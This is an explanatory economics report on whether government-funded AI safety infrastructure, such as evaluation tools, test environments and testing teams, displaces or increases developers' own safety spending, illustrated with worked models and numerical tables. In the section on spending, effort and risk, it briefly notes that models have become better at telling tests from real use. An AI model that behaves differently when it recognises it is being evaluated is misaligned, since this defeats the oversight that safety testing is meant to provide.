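# Does publicly funded AI safety infrastructure replace or increase developers' own safety investment?

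## What is shared safety infrastructure, and what would it mean to crowd out private spending?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, pay for a good deal of safety work themselves. They test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse after release. Governments now pay for some of the same work, and for tools that make it easier. Shared safety infrastructure means the tools, test environments, data, testing staff or research that governments supply and that several developers can use to make their models safe, or to show that they are safe.

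Public spending on shared safety infrastructure can change how much developers spend on safety themselves. A company that receives a free testing tool may cancel the one it was building, or it may test more because the tool makes testing easier. Economists call it "crowding out" when public provision reduces private spending and "crowding in" when public provision increases it.

### What the state supplies, and in what form

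Evaluation software is the easiest part to share. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or safeguards, and the software gives the model tasks, then records and scores its answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute publishes one such program, Inspect, and *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, suggests that other public institutes offer similar tools. A secure test environment might be a sealed network of dummy computers where a model can attempt a cyberattack without reaching real machines. Government testing teams are public employees, such as biologists who check before a release whether a model would help someone engineer a pathogen. Thurnherr and colleagues see advantages in having the state do such work because its staff can use classified information and do not depend for their income on the developer whose model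 they test.

Incident databases collect reports of harm and near misses, so one developer can learn from the failure of another's chatbot. Grants and computing time support research, such as a university group's study of why models produce confident-sounding falsehoods.

The form of public help matters as much as its content. A developer can use or ignore a free tool but cannot turn it into cash. A price subsidy, such as a tax credit for safety research, reduces what the developer pays for each additional unit of work. A developer can spend a grant on work it had already planned and move its own money elsewhere, unless the state attaches conditions and checks that they are met. With a public testing service, state employees do the work and the developer mainly provides access to its model.

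### Why developers spend less than society would want

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 million and prevents expected harm of 3 million, of which the developer would bear half a million. The developer has no financial reason to buy it, although society would gain 2 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this mismatch. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. The report adds that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one.

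Courts can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes, but only up to the value of its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, tests this limit with a hypothetical $20 billion liability. Based on company finances in mid-2025, it finds that bankruptcy would be plausible for several AI startups but very unlikely for companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet. The paper gives more weight to the race for market share than to limited assets.

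Another reason for low spending is that rivals can use a developer's safety research without paying for it. A public good is something one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which users cannot easily be excluded. A published method for detecting when a model lies fits this definition well, since every rival can use it but only the developer that found it paid for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that exploratory research has large upfront costs and uncertain results, which, together with rivals' free use of the findings, is the standard case for public research grants. The same incentive applies beyond research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a developer gains when its competitors tighten their security but would rather not pay for such measures itself. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*,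 applies the argument to preparing for accidents, where the benefits spread across many parties but the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps emergency capacity in reserve.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier's safety work benefits all of its customers, but the supplier earns a return on that work only through the fees it can negotiate. If it charges subscriptions and has half the bargaining power, it collects half of the gain and pays all of the cost. Its investment can then be less than half of the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit. By Tsoy's formulas, it is about a quarter of that level if customers also do some safety work of their own and the parameter for how well the supplier's general safety data carry over to each customer's tasks is set at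 one half. The values of one half for bargaining power and carry-over are only illustrative, and the model covers everyday errors such as bad advice or toxic language, not catastrophes.

The case for underinvestment is weaker for safety work that attracts customers. A company that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would win customers, so competition should produce plenty of spending on that problem, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* acknowledges. In Tsoy's model, competing businesses spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit, because each is trying to get ahead of the others. The case is much stronger for rare disasters, where customers cannot see what the money bought, but direct evidence is thin even there. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* relies on press reports of rushed tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling future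 superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. This evidence does not measure the gap in money, but it does suggest that public funds would displace the least private spending if they went towards preventing rare disasters.

### Testers' time runs out, software does not

Much of what governments provide is not a public good in the strict sense. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) sorts goods by two properties: whether one party's use leaves less for others (rivalry), and whether users can be kept out (excludability). Open-source evaluation tools are largely non-rivalrous and non-excludable, since a thousand companies can run the same program, though somebody has to keep it up to date. Computing power, research funding and skilled people are rivalrous and excludable, much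 like ordinary private goods.

Shared safety infrastructure varies in how many developers can use it at once, but access to each kind can be restricted. Time that a government team spends testing one company's model is not available for testing another's. The team's managers choose which models to test, and a developer can refuse to hand over its model unless the law requires it. A secure test environment can serve many users until its machines are fully in use, and its operator can turn applicants away. An incident database stays useful however many people read it, but access can be limited to members.

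These limits probably affect how developers respond. A company can drop its own testing software once a free program does the same job, because the program will remain available. It would be rash to dismiss its testers and rely on a public team, which may have no opening in the week before a launch. Developers may also engage in strategic delay, which means postponing an investment because another party may make it first. For example, a developer that expects the state to build a test environment next year may hold off building one now.

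### Putting a number on displacement

The crowding-out rate is the fall in private spending per unit of public spending. Suppose developers together spend £75 million on safety. The state then spends £30 million, and developers cut their own spending by £22.5 million, to £52.5 million. The crowding-out rate is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75. Total spending rises by £7.5 million, to £82.5 million, and this increase is the programme's additionality. These figures are only illustrative, and the size of any actual cut would depend on developers' budgets and how much they value safety.

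| Response to public spending of 30 | Crowding-out rate | Developers spend | Total | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | 1 | 45 | 75 | 0 |
| Partial displacement | 0.75 | 52.5 | 82.5 | 7.5 |
| No response | 0 | 75 | 105 | 30 |
| Crowding in | −0.2 | 81 | 111 | 36 |

If public funding displaces only part of developers' safety spending, total spending still rises. In the second row of the table, headlines about companies "cutting safety budgets" after a public programme begins would be true, and so would a minister's claim that more money now goes to safety.

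Developers' response depends largely on whether public provision lowers the value of additional private safety work, making it a substitute, or raises that value, making it a complement. For example, a state team is a substitute if it runs the same test a developer was about to run. Tsoy's model includes the same relation between a supplier and its customers, who do less safety work when the supplier does more, although the combined level never falls as a result.

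Many kinds of shared infrastructure can either replace or increase a company's own safety spending, depending on the company's goals. Suppose free software halves the time an engineer needs for each test. If a company has a long queue of tests worth running, each hour of engineering now uncovers more faults, so the company has reason to pay for more hours. If it only wants to get through a fixed checklist, it finishes sooner and has no reason to pay for further hours.

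### Spending, effort and risk

Private safety spending is the money developers spend on safety. Total safety effort is the amount of useful safety work done, whoever pays for it. Remaining risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that is still possible after that work. Spending is the easiest of the three to measure, but a government that funds safety work cares about it only as a means to reduce risk.

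A developer's safety spending can fall while the amount of testing it does rises. Suppose a developer spends 10 million a year on writing test software and 20 million on running tests, and the state then releases better software for free. The developer stops writing its own software and spends 4 million of the savings on more tests. Its safety budget falls from 30 million to 24 million, but its model is tested more thoroughly.

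A price subsidy can have the same effect. In Tsoy's model, a business buys safety data until the next batch costs more than it saves in accidents. Suppose for simplicity that accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of data, and ignore the supplier's contribution. If the state then pays half the price, the business buys about 41% more data while its own bill falls by about 29%. The crowding-out rate is roughly 0.41, even though the policy increased safety effort.

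Adding public and private money together can also mislead, because a public pound may not buy as much useful work as a private one. The total of 82.5 in the earlier example measures effort only if the two buy the same amount. Tsoy assumes that a supplier's general safety data are worth less to a business than data about the business's own tasks. With the carry-over parameter again at one half, 100 units of general data are worth as much as 10 units of task-specific data. Public money could instead buy more useful work than private money when it funds a government team with classified knowledge of pathogens, which developers cannot buy.

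More effort does not guarantee less risk, either. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Extra hours spent on a test that a model recognises may reduce risk very little. Developers may also respond to better safety by taking more risks, such as releasing models faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Total effort would then rise without reducing the overall risk.

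### What a treasury needs to know

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, requires officials to compare their options with "business as usual", the outcome they would expect without the proposal. For safety infrastructure, business as usual includes the 75 that developers would have spent anyway. An official who ignores that spending will credit the programme with 30 of new safety spending when it added only 7.5, and will understate the cost of each added unit by a factor of four.

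Developers keep the missing 22.5 and can spend it on chips, salaries or dividends. The UK government defines social value as value to UK residents, so a saving that ends up with foreign shareholders should count for little in a British appraisal.

Appraisers following the guidance also calculate switching values, the points at which a change in one assumption stops an option from being value for money. The crowding-out rate is an obvious assumption to test this way. If one unit of added safety spending is worth *v* to the public, and the developers' savings are worth nothing to the public, then each unit of public money returns *v* × (1 − rate). The programme breaks even when the rate equals 1 − 1/*v*. If added safety is worth twice its cost, the programme fails at any rate above 0.5, including the example's 0.75. If it is worth ten times its cost, as someone worried about catastrophes might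 well believe, the programme at least breaks even at rates up to 0.9. A treasury unsure of both numbers can still compare two bids for the same 30, because funding a test that every developer already runs could displace far more private money than funding research that none of them would fund.

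## When does public provision simply replace what developers would have spent?

In economic theory, public provision can displace private spending completely (a crowding-out rate of exactly 1). *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) proved that when several people contribute voluntarily to a public good, moving income from one contributor to another does not change the total amount they provide. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that if a government provides some of the good with money raised from existing contributors, they cut their own contributions by the same amount. Economists call this result neutrality.

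### A tax that changes nothing

In a simple example, three contributors, who could be developers, each have 100 to divide between private uses and a common safety fund. Each benefits from the whole fund and treats the others' payments as given. Each maximises ln(private use) + ln(fund), which weights the two equally and makes one more unit of either worth 1 divided by the amount already there. A contributor therefore keeps paying in until private use equals the fund. That happens when each gives 25, which leaves 75 for each contributor's private use and 75 in the fund.

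Now the government taxes each contributor 10 and puts the 30 into the fund. If they all kept giving 25, each would have 65 left and the fund would grow to 105, so each cuts back to 15. That again leaves each contributor with 75 for private use and the fund with 75. Each still pays 25 in all, but 10 of it is now a tax.

Warr's proof adds up the contributors' budgets. Each contributor's private spending equals the fund, so the three private amounts and the fund are four equal shares of the group's 300, or 75 each, no matter who owns which part of the 300. If the government moved 10 from one contributor to another, the first would give 15 and the second 35, and the fund would still be 75. The contributors need not have the same tastes. In Warr's general version, each contributor's private spending depends only on prices and the size of the fund, so only the group's total income matters once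 the budgets are added together.

Money from outside the group increases the fund. If outsiders pay the 30, the total to divide is 330 and each of the four shares is 82.5. Each contributor now gives 17.5, so private contributions fall by 22.5 in total and the crowding-out rate is 0.75. In effect, the outside money makes the contributors richer, and they spend only a quarter of the gain on the fund.

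| Who pays for public provision | Public provision | Each contributor gives | Each keeps | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Contributors, taxed 10 each | 30 | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| Outsiders | 30 | 17.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Contributors, taxed 30 each | 90 | 0 | 70 | 90 |

The rate of 0.75 is specific to this example. With ten contributors instead of three, it would be 0.91, because each could rely on more money from the others. If the three contributors gave the fund twice as much weight as private use, it would be 0.6.

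### How much of this applies to developers?

Neutrality holds only if everyone who pays the tax was already contributing and the tax takes no more from anyone than they were giving. The last row of the table fails the second condition because the tax of 30 is more than the 25 each contributor gave. Nobody can give less than zero, so the fund grows to 90.

The first condition fails easily. In the example, a fourth person with an income of 60 would give nothing, because the fund of 75 already exceeds that person's income, so taxing such people adds to the fund. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that the share of people who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows, and concluded that the model has little predictive power for charity. His objection applies less to frontier developers, because there are only a few of them. But most of the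 public money for AI safety presumably comes from taxpayers who do not fund any developer's safety team. The case in which outsiders pay is therefore the better guide, and it implies partial displacement for contributors like those in the example.

Contributors in Warr's model also care only about the total amount of the good, so a unit provided by the government is a perfect substitute for one they provide themselves. A free copy of a test that a developer already runs is close to a perfect substitute, but the work of a government team that uses classified information is not. A tool that makes the developer's own tests more productive may even lead the developer to spend more.

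Warr's model has only one privately funded public good, and he notes that the proof does not extend directly to two or more. Developers fund many kinds of safety work, including defences against hackers and tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. The proof can still apply if developers pay for one kind and the state pays for all the others. It does not show that public spending reduces a developer's whole safety budget one for one.

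Another assumption is that nobody cares who does the giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, instead assumed that people get some satisfaction from their own gifts, which he called warm glow. Crowding out is then incomplete, because paying a tax does not give the same satisfaction as making a gift. If each contributor in the three-contributor example also values the logarithm of their own gift, at one sixth of the weight they put on the fund, each gives 33.3 without a tax and the fund holds 100. After a tax of 10 each, they each give about 26.1 and the fund rises to about 108. The crowding-out rate is therefore 0.73, even though contributors pay the whole tax.

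A developer has some commercial reason to keep its own safety team even when the state offers the same tests. Its own testers learn how its models fail, and its published research may help it recruit, while public work brings neither benefit.

Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, researchers unexpectedly moved income between members of a group. The group's total contributions did not change, as Warr predicted, but individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts. Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* tested a tax that pays for public provision and found incomplete crowding out.

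These two results are compatible. When income moves between members, those who lose money cut their gifts by too little and those who gain raise theirs by too little, so the errors can cancel out. When the government taxes everyone, they all cut their gifts by too little, so the total rises. Such experiments are better evidence of people's giving habits than of how a company's finance department would respond.

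### When contributors do not know each other's finances

The worked example also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's income. Barbieri and Malueg (2014) drop this assumption in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* (BBV stands for Bergstrom, Blume and Varian). In their model, each contributor knows their own income but only the range and likelihood of other people's. If the public money comes from outside, private contributions still fall by less than the public outlay. If the government instead raises the money by charging a fixed sum to people who would contribute at any income they might have, displacement is still exactly one for one.

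A tax proportional to income can push displacement above or below one for one, because it takes more in good years than in bad ones and so makes each contributor's remaining income less variable. Some people give little until they are well off and then give much more of each additional pound. Their average gift depends heavily on the good years, so smoothing their income reduces it, and displacement exceeds one for one. For people whose gifts level off as they get richer, smoothing raises the average gift, and displacement is less than one for one. If gifts rise in a straight line with income, smoothing leaves the average gift unchanged, and displacement is exactly one for one.

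The size of the effect matters more for policy than its direction, and the effect is tiny in Barbieri and Malueg's example. Two contributors each have an income of 1, 1.5 or 2, with equal probability, and the government contributes 0.2 from a proportional tax. They calculate a crowding-out rate of about 0.999 when gifts level off and about 1.002 when gifts accelerate. At least with numbers like these, uncertainty about incomes is therefore a weak reason to expect less or more than full displacement.

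Uncertainty about a project's quality may matter more. Heutel finds that government grants attract private donations, which fits the idea that donors treat a grant as a sign that a project is worth funding.

### Companies that stop when safety no longer pays

The contributors in the example spend part of any windfall on the fund. A company that maximises profit has no reason to do this, because it buys safety work until one more unit would save less than it costs, and a windfall does not change that comparison.

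Suppose a company's accident costs are 100 divided by the number of units of safety work it has. At *n* units, one more saves about 100/*n*², so if a unit costs 1, the company stops at 10. If the state supplies 4 units free, the company buys 6. If the state supplies 9, it buys 1. In both cases each free unit replaces one the company would have bought, a crowding-out rate of 1, whether the money came from the company, its rivals or the general taxpayer. The total rises only when the state supplies more than 10 units. With 12 free units, the company buys none and has 12.

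Full displacement therefore needs fewer conditions for companies than for Warr's contributors, because outside money no longer reduces it. The company must still be able to afford all 10 units itself. A startup with enough cash for only 7 would keep buying 7 if the state gave it 2 more, so the crowding-out rate would be zero. A developer whose leaders care about safety for its own sake may also put some of its savings back into safety, as the contributors in the example did.

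### A shared layer that businesses add to

In Tsoy's supply-chain model, businesses follow the same stopping rule when they add to their language-model supplier's safety work. The supplier first decides how much general safety data to buy, then negotiates its fee with each business. Each business then buys additional safety data for its own use of the model, and finally the businesses compete for customers.

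Tsoy writes the supplier's investment as *n* and its value to each business as n^ρ, where the carry-over parameter ρ is between 0 and 1. The shared effective investment, n^ρ, is an amount of useful work, not money.

A business that buys *k* units of its own therefore has k + n^ρ in total. It chooses *k* to minimise the sum of its accident losses and its data bill:

A × b / (k + n^ρ)^β + λ × k

Here *b* is the size of the accident costs that more data can reduce, *A* measures how strongly costs affect the business's profit, β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate, and λ is the price of a unit of data. The business stops when the next unit would reduce losses by exactly λ. Solving for that point gives a target total:

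k_m = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

The business buys whatever is missing from the target, and nothing if the supplier has already reached it:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The company in the earlier example fits these formulas, with A × b = 100 and both β and λ equal to 1, so k_m is 10. Each company buys 6 if the shared effective investment is 4, and nothing if it is 12.

Tsoy gets the same rule for any formula in which accident costs keep falling at a diminishing rate as data accumulate. The important assumption is that the shared data and the business's own data simply add together. If shared data made the business's own data more effective, the business could have a reason to buy more of its own.

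### Subsidising the supplier or its customers

In the model, a subsidy's effect also depends on who receives it. While businesses are still adding their own data, a subsidy to the supplier increases the shared layer, but the businesses add that much less, so the total stays at k_m. A subsidy to the businesses lowers the price λ, which raises k_m.

As an illustration, suppose the supplier has 16 customers, charges subscriptions and holds half the bargaining power, with ρ at one half, k_m at 10 and data costing everyone 1 per unit. By Tsoy's formulas, the supplier then buys 15 units of data. Tsoy counts the model's original safety as one more unit, so the shared effective investment is 4, the square root of 16. The table compares this starting point with a subsidy that halves the price of data, first for the supplier and then for the businesses.

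| | Shared effective investment | Each business adds | Total per business | State pays | Companies pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 111 |
| Half price for the supplier | 8 | 2 | 10 | 31.5 | 63.5 |
| Half price for the businesses | 2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 97.1 | 100.1 |

The supplier's subsidy doubles the shared layer but does not improve anyone's safety. Private spending falls by 47.5 while the state pays 31.5, so the crowding-out rate in money is about 1.5. The fall is this large because one unit of shared data replaces purchases by 16 companies at once. The subsidy lowers the combined spending of the state and the companies from 111 to 95 for the same level of safety, but it does not reduce accidents.

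Subsidizing the businesses raises the total by 41%, with a crowding-out rate of only about 0.11. But it costs the state three times as much, and the state would have to check that the money was spent on safety data. The supplier cuts its own purchases from 15 units to 3. When businesses can buy their own data cheaply, the supplier's data save them less money, so it can't charge as much for them.

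In this example, a subsidy raises the total only if it covers more than 60% of the supplier's costs. By then the businesses have stopped buying data, so further subsidy makes every product safer. Tsoy finds that this can also happen without a subsidy if the supplier has enough customers. Similarly, an audit that requires the supplier to invest at least 7 would leave the total at 10, whereas a minimum of 12 would raise it to 12. Higher fines for accidents raise the businesses' target without public money, but they reduce profits and may discourage companies from using the technology.

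### Putting the state in the supplier's place

In Tsoy's model, the shared provider is a private frontier developer, and the businesses that add to its work are its customers. To apply the model to public infrastructure, we have to treat the state as the supplier and developers as the customers. The rule for topping up still applies if public and private work add together, but the rule for how much the supplier invests doesn't, because the supplier in the model invests to charge higher fees and a government that gives its tools away has no such motive.

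A government could also give safety data directly to a private supplier. In Tsoy's model, the supplier's best choice depends on the total amount of general data, so it would cut its own purchases by one unit for each unit it received. If it would have bought 15 units and received 10 free, it would buy 5, and nothing would change for the businesses.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk, but the stopping rule suggests that public provision would displace much less private spending on preventing rare disasters, because a company would bear so little of the damage. If A × b were 1 instead of 100, the company would buy just 1 unit on its own. If the state then provided 12 units, it could displace at most 1, and the total would rise by at least 11. This extrapolates from the formula and depends on developers spending little on such risks to begin with.

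### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar supply chain and reaches a different result. A developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it, for example for medical screening. They first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can add more. In the paper's simplest case, revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each party's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

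Without regulation, the specialist in this version does not cut back when the developer does more. Each extra unit of safety brings in the same revenue, and its cost depends only on how much the specialist has already added. The specialist therefore adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, and the crowding-out rate is 0. For Tsoy's businesses, by contrast, each extra unit of safety is worth less than the last, while the price of data stays the same. Real developers probably face both a falling benefit and a rising cost, because a safety team gets harder to expand as it grows. In that case, their crowding-out rate would lie between 0 and 1.

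A legal minimum can lead the specialist to add more safety and the developer to add none, leaving the product less safe overall. In a simple case of the model, each unit of final safety earns each party 2, and each pays the square of what it adds. Both add 1, so the final level is 2, and each makes a profit of 3. A regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8, which is below the level it already had. The developer can now add nothing, because the specialist must meet the minimum and still makes a small profit by reaching 1.8 alone. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, and the product's safety falls to 1.8. With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe.

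The specialist now fills whatever gap the developer leaves, so each unit the developer adds would replace one of the specialist's. The rule has raised the crowding-out rate from 0 to 1. Public infrastructure could likewise replace developers' own safety investment one for one if the law required them to meet a fixed standard and they had no commercial reason to exceed it.

Laufer and colleagues find the same effect in a larger numerical example with three specialists, where both safety and performance matter. A safety minimum of 1.2 for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer prevents this. They also find that well-chosen minimums for the developer and the specialists can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

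In Tsoy's model, weak rules do not have this effect. A minimum below the businesses' own target changes nothing, and one above it raises the total. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. Tsoy's supplier negotiates its fees after it invests, so it can charge customers for part of the money its safety work saves them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer agrees to its share of the revenue before it invests, so it earns nothing extra by reducing the specialist's costs.

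## When does public provision make developers spend more?

Public safety work displaces private work most completely when total safety is the sum of the two, as in Tsoy's model. Public provision increases private work if it makes further work by the developer more useful, or cheap enough that the developer wants to do more of it.

To state this as a condition, let *x* be the developer's own safety effort and *g* the amount the state provides. The developer's benefit is B(x, g), its cost is C(x, g), and it chooses the *x* that makes B − C as large as possible. If it already does some safety work, and each further unit is worth less relative to its cost, then a small increase in *g* raises *x* when

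∂²B/∂x∂g − ∂²C/∂x∂g > 0

The first term, a cross-derivative, measures how much the benefit of one more unit of private effort changes when the state provides slightly more. The second measures how much the cost of that unit changes. Private effort therefore rises if public provision raises the benefit of the next unit by more than it raises the cost, or lowers the cost by more than it lowers the benefit.

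Public provision can increase developers' own spending at first, then reduce it as the provision grows. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, discusses a formula from earlier work by Gordon and Loeb on computer security. In a simple version, a company that has a probability *v* of suffering a breach can reduce it to v^(x+1) by spending *x* million. Suppose a breach would cost the company 10 million. If *v* is 0.9, the first million lowers the probability only to 0.81 and saves 0.9 million in expected losses, so the company spends nothing. If free public tools bring *v* down to 0.7, the first million saves 2.1 million, and the company does best to spend about 2.6 million. If the tools bring *v* down to 0.2, little risk remains and the company spends only about 0.7 million.

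Lelarge also proves that for this formula, and many others, a company that minimises its expected costs never spends more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without protection. The company with *v* at 0.7 would expect to lose 7 million without protection, so its spending of 2.6 million is close to the ceiling. The formula assumes a particular relationship between security spending and risk, which may not hold for AI safeguards. If a similar ceiling did apply, it would limit how much public provision could increase spending by a developer that bears only a small share of the harm.

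### When an evaluation costs half as much

Suppose a developer runs 100 evaluations that cost 10 each, and a shared tool reduces the cost to 5. How many it then runs depends on its price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in quantity for each 1% fall in price. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies the number of evaluations by 2^e and total spending on them by 2^(e−1).

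| Elasticity | Evaluations before | Evaluations after | Spending before | Spending after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 141 | 1,000 | 707 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The developer does more testing in every row, but it spends more only if the elasticity is above 1. The elasticity is higher when evaluations lose value more slowly as the developer runs more of them. Doubling the number of evaluations reduces the value of the next one to 25% of its earlier level at an elasticity of 0.5, and to about 71% at an elasticity of 2.

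The elasticity is probably well below 1 for a developer with a fixed checklist. It could be much higher for a team looking for ways around a model's safeguards, because each new attack might reveal a weakness that earlier ones missed.

### Which costs can a shared tool lower?

A tool that halves the whole cost of an evaluation would be unusual. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives costs for many recent evaluations, counting computing time and fees for using models but not evaluators' salaries. One of the most expensive is PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to replicate 20 research papers. Each run costs about $9,500, including about $8,000 in fees for the agent and $1,320 for another model to grade its work. Agents' results vary from run to run, and running the test eight times would cost more than $75,000.

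Free testing software saves engineers' time but doesn't reduce those fees. If engineers account for a fifth of an evaluation's cost and the software halves their work, the price falls by only 10%. Even with an elasticity of 2, the developer's spending would rise by about 11%, compared with 100% in the table.

Some shared tools could reduce the fees. Grading one PaperBench paper costs $66 with a small model and about $830 with a larger one, so a public body could save evaluators a lot of money by checking when the small model's grades are reliable. Advice on how to set up agents might also help. On one web-browsing test, one combination of model and software scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

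Researchers have shortened older benchmarks, in which a model simply answers questions, enough to cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Shorter tests may be of limited use for safety, because they can rank models correctly and still miss a rare but dangerous failure.

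Hugging Face also recommends sharing detailed results, because laboratories, academics and auditors often pay to run the same test on the same model. Sharing would mostly help outsiders. A developer can reuse published results for its rivals' models, but no results exist yet for a model it has just trained.

Evaluations also cost a frontier developer little compared with training. The article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even $75,000 for a repeated PaperBench test is at most 0.15% of that. Halving the test's price would probably not change how many tests the developer runs, since staff and the time left before launch are more likely to be the limits. A university group or a small company might be unable to afford the test at all, so cheaper evaluation could increase testing by outsiders much more than by frontier developers.

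### Using outside research takes researchers

Public research can increase private research if companies need their own experts to use the public findings. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that companies do research partly to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. In their model, the flow of knowledge between companies can increase an industry's research spending, whereas in the usual theory, free access to rivals' findings reduces it. They also found in statistical tests that the ease of learning affects how companies' research spending responds to other conditions in their industry.

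If a developer can use public findings without any staff of its own, the findings replace its research one for one. Suppose instead that only its researchers can adapt public work, and that each produces one useful result a month and adapts one more. Public research then doubles each researcher's output, which is equivalent to halving the cost of a result. The developer will keep its research team, but will expand it only if its elasticity of demand for results is above 1.

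In *Governmental Provision of Public Goods Need Not Crowd Out Private Provision*, Kondo and Glazer (2016) find a similarly conditional result for households that must spend time to enjoy a public good, such as a clean beach. If the government pays for the good with a tax on wages, people work less and have more time to enjoy it, so total spending on it can rise. If the government instead charges everyone a fixed sum, private contributions can again fall by as much as the government spends. Requiring a private input is therefore not enough to prevent displacement.

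Absorptive capacity is probably a weak reason to expect more spending by frontier developers. They already employ many researchers who can read a public laboratory's paper, so one more safety researcher may add little to what they can absorb. Governments also try to make their tools easy to use, which reduces the need for in-house experts. Small developers may have too little absorptive capacity for the argument to apply. Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that more outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to build absorptive capacity when it is very low. A startup with no safety staff, for example, may ignore even a very good new method for detecting deception. The argument fits best where a company has some expertise and the public work is hard to apply, for example because engineers must adapt a new technique to each model.

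### When safety depends on the weakest developer

Someone who wants help making a pathogen can try several models and use the one that refuses least, so stronger safeguards at one developer achieve little while another's remain weak. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, found that people tend to underprovide public goods much less when the smallest contribution decides the outcome than when contributions add up.

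Varian explains in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when the smallest effort decides the outcome, each party gains by matching the others, up to the most it would be willing to do, and gains nothing by doing more. When efforts add up, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. Laboratory experiments support this contrast. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding when the smallest contribution counted and the most when only the largest did.

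Suppose three developers would pay for at most 8, 6 and 3 units of safeguards, at a cost of 1 per unit. The best they can achieve on their own is 3 units each, so they spend 9 in total. If the state brings the third developer up to 6 units, the other two will also go up to 6.

The effect on private spending depends on how the state provides the units. If it gives the third developer 3 free units, that developer stops paying for its own 3, so its total stays the same and the other two don't spend more. If the state provides all 6 units, the third developer spends nothing, but the other two raise their spending by 3 each, so private spending rises from 9 to 12. If the state provides 3 units on condition that the third developer keeps paying for the other 3, private spending rises to 15 and the state pays half as much as it would for all 6.

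The main difficulty for AI is reaching the developer with the weakest safety measures. That developer may be in another country, or may be a hobbyist who has removed the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. Public help for the developers a government can reach would not raise the minimum level of safety, and other developers would have no new reason to do more.

Safety research may be closer to the opposite case, which Hirshleifer calls best-shot. If everyone can copy the best published method for detecting deception, second-best methods are worth little. A strong public laboratory could lead developers to abandon their own projects.

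### When protection is worth more if others have it

A company's safety can also depend on other companies without being determined entirely by the weakest one. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of two airlines that exchange luggage. Each can pay to screen the bags it checks in, but neither has time to screen the bags it receives from the other.

In their numerical example, screening costs 185 and an explosion costs 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of an explosion from a bag it checked in. If the other airline doesn't screen either, there is also a 10% chance that a bag transferred from it contains a bomb.

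If the other airline screens its bags, screening saves an airline 200, which is more than the 185 it costs. If the other airline does not screen, a transferred bomb could destroy the plane anyway. A second bomb would do no further damage, so screening saves only 90% of the 200, or 180, which is less than it costs. The airlines may therefore end up both screening, at a cost of 185 each, or both not screening, at an expected cost of 280 each. In the second case, neither has a reason to start screening on its own.

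In this situation, a small subsidy can lead to much more private spending. If the state pays 6 of the first airline's costs, screening costs that airline 179 and is worthwhile whatever the other does. The second airline then has a reason to pay 185, so public spending of 6 leads to private spending of 364.

This depends on protection being incomplete. A later paper with the same main title, *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), compares the airlines with people who can get a completely effective vaccine. A vaccinated person is safe whatever others do, so each vaccination lowers the risk to everyone else, which makes vaccination less valuable to them. Complete protection has the same effect in Lelarge's network model, but with incomplete protection, the incentive to invest can rise at first as others invest, then fall as most of them do.

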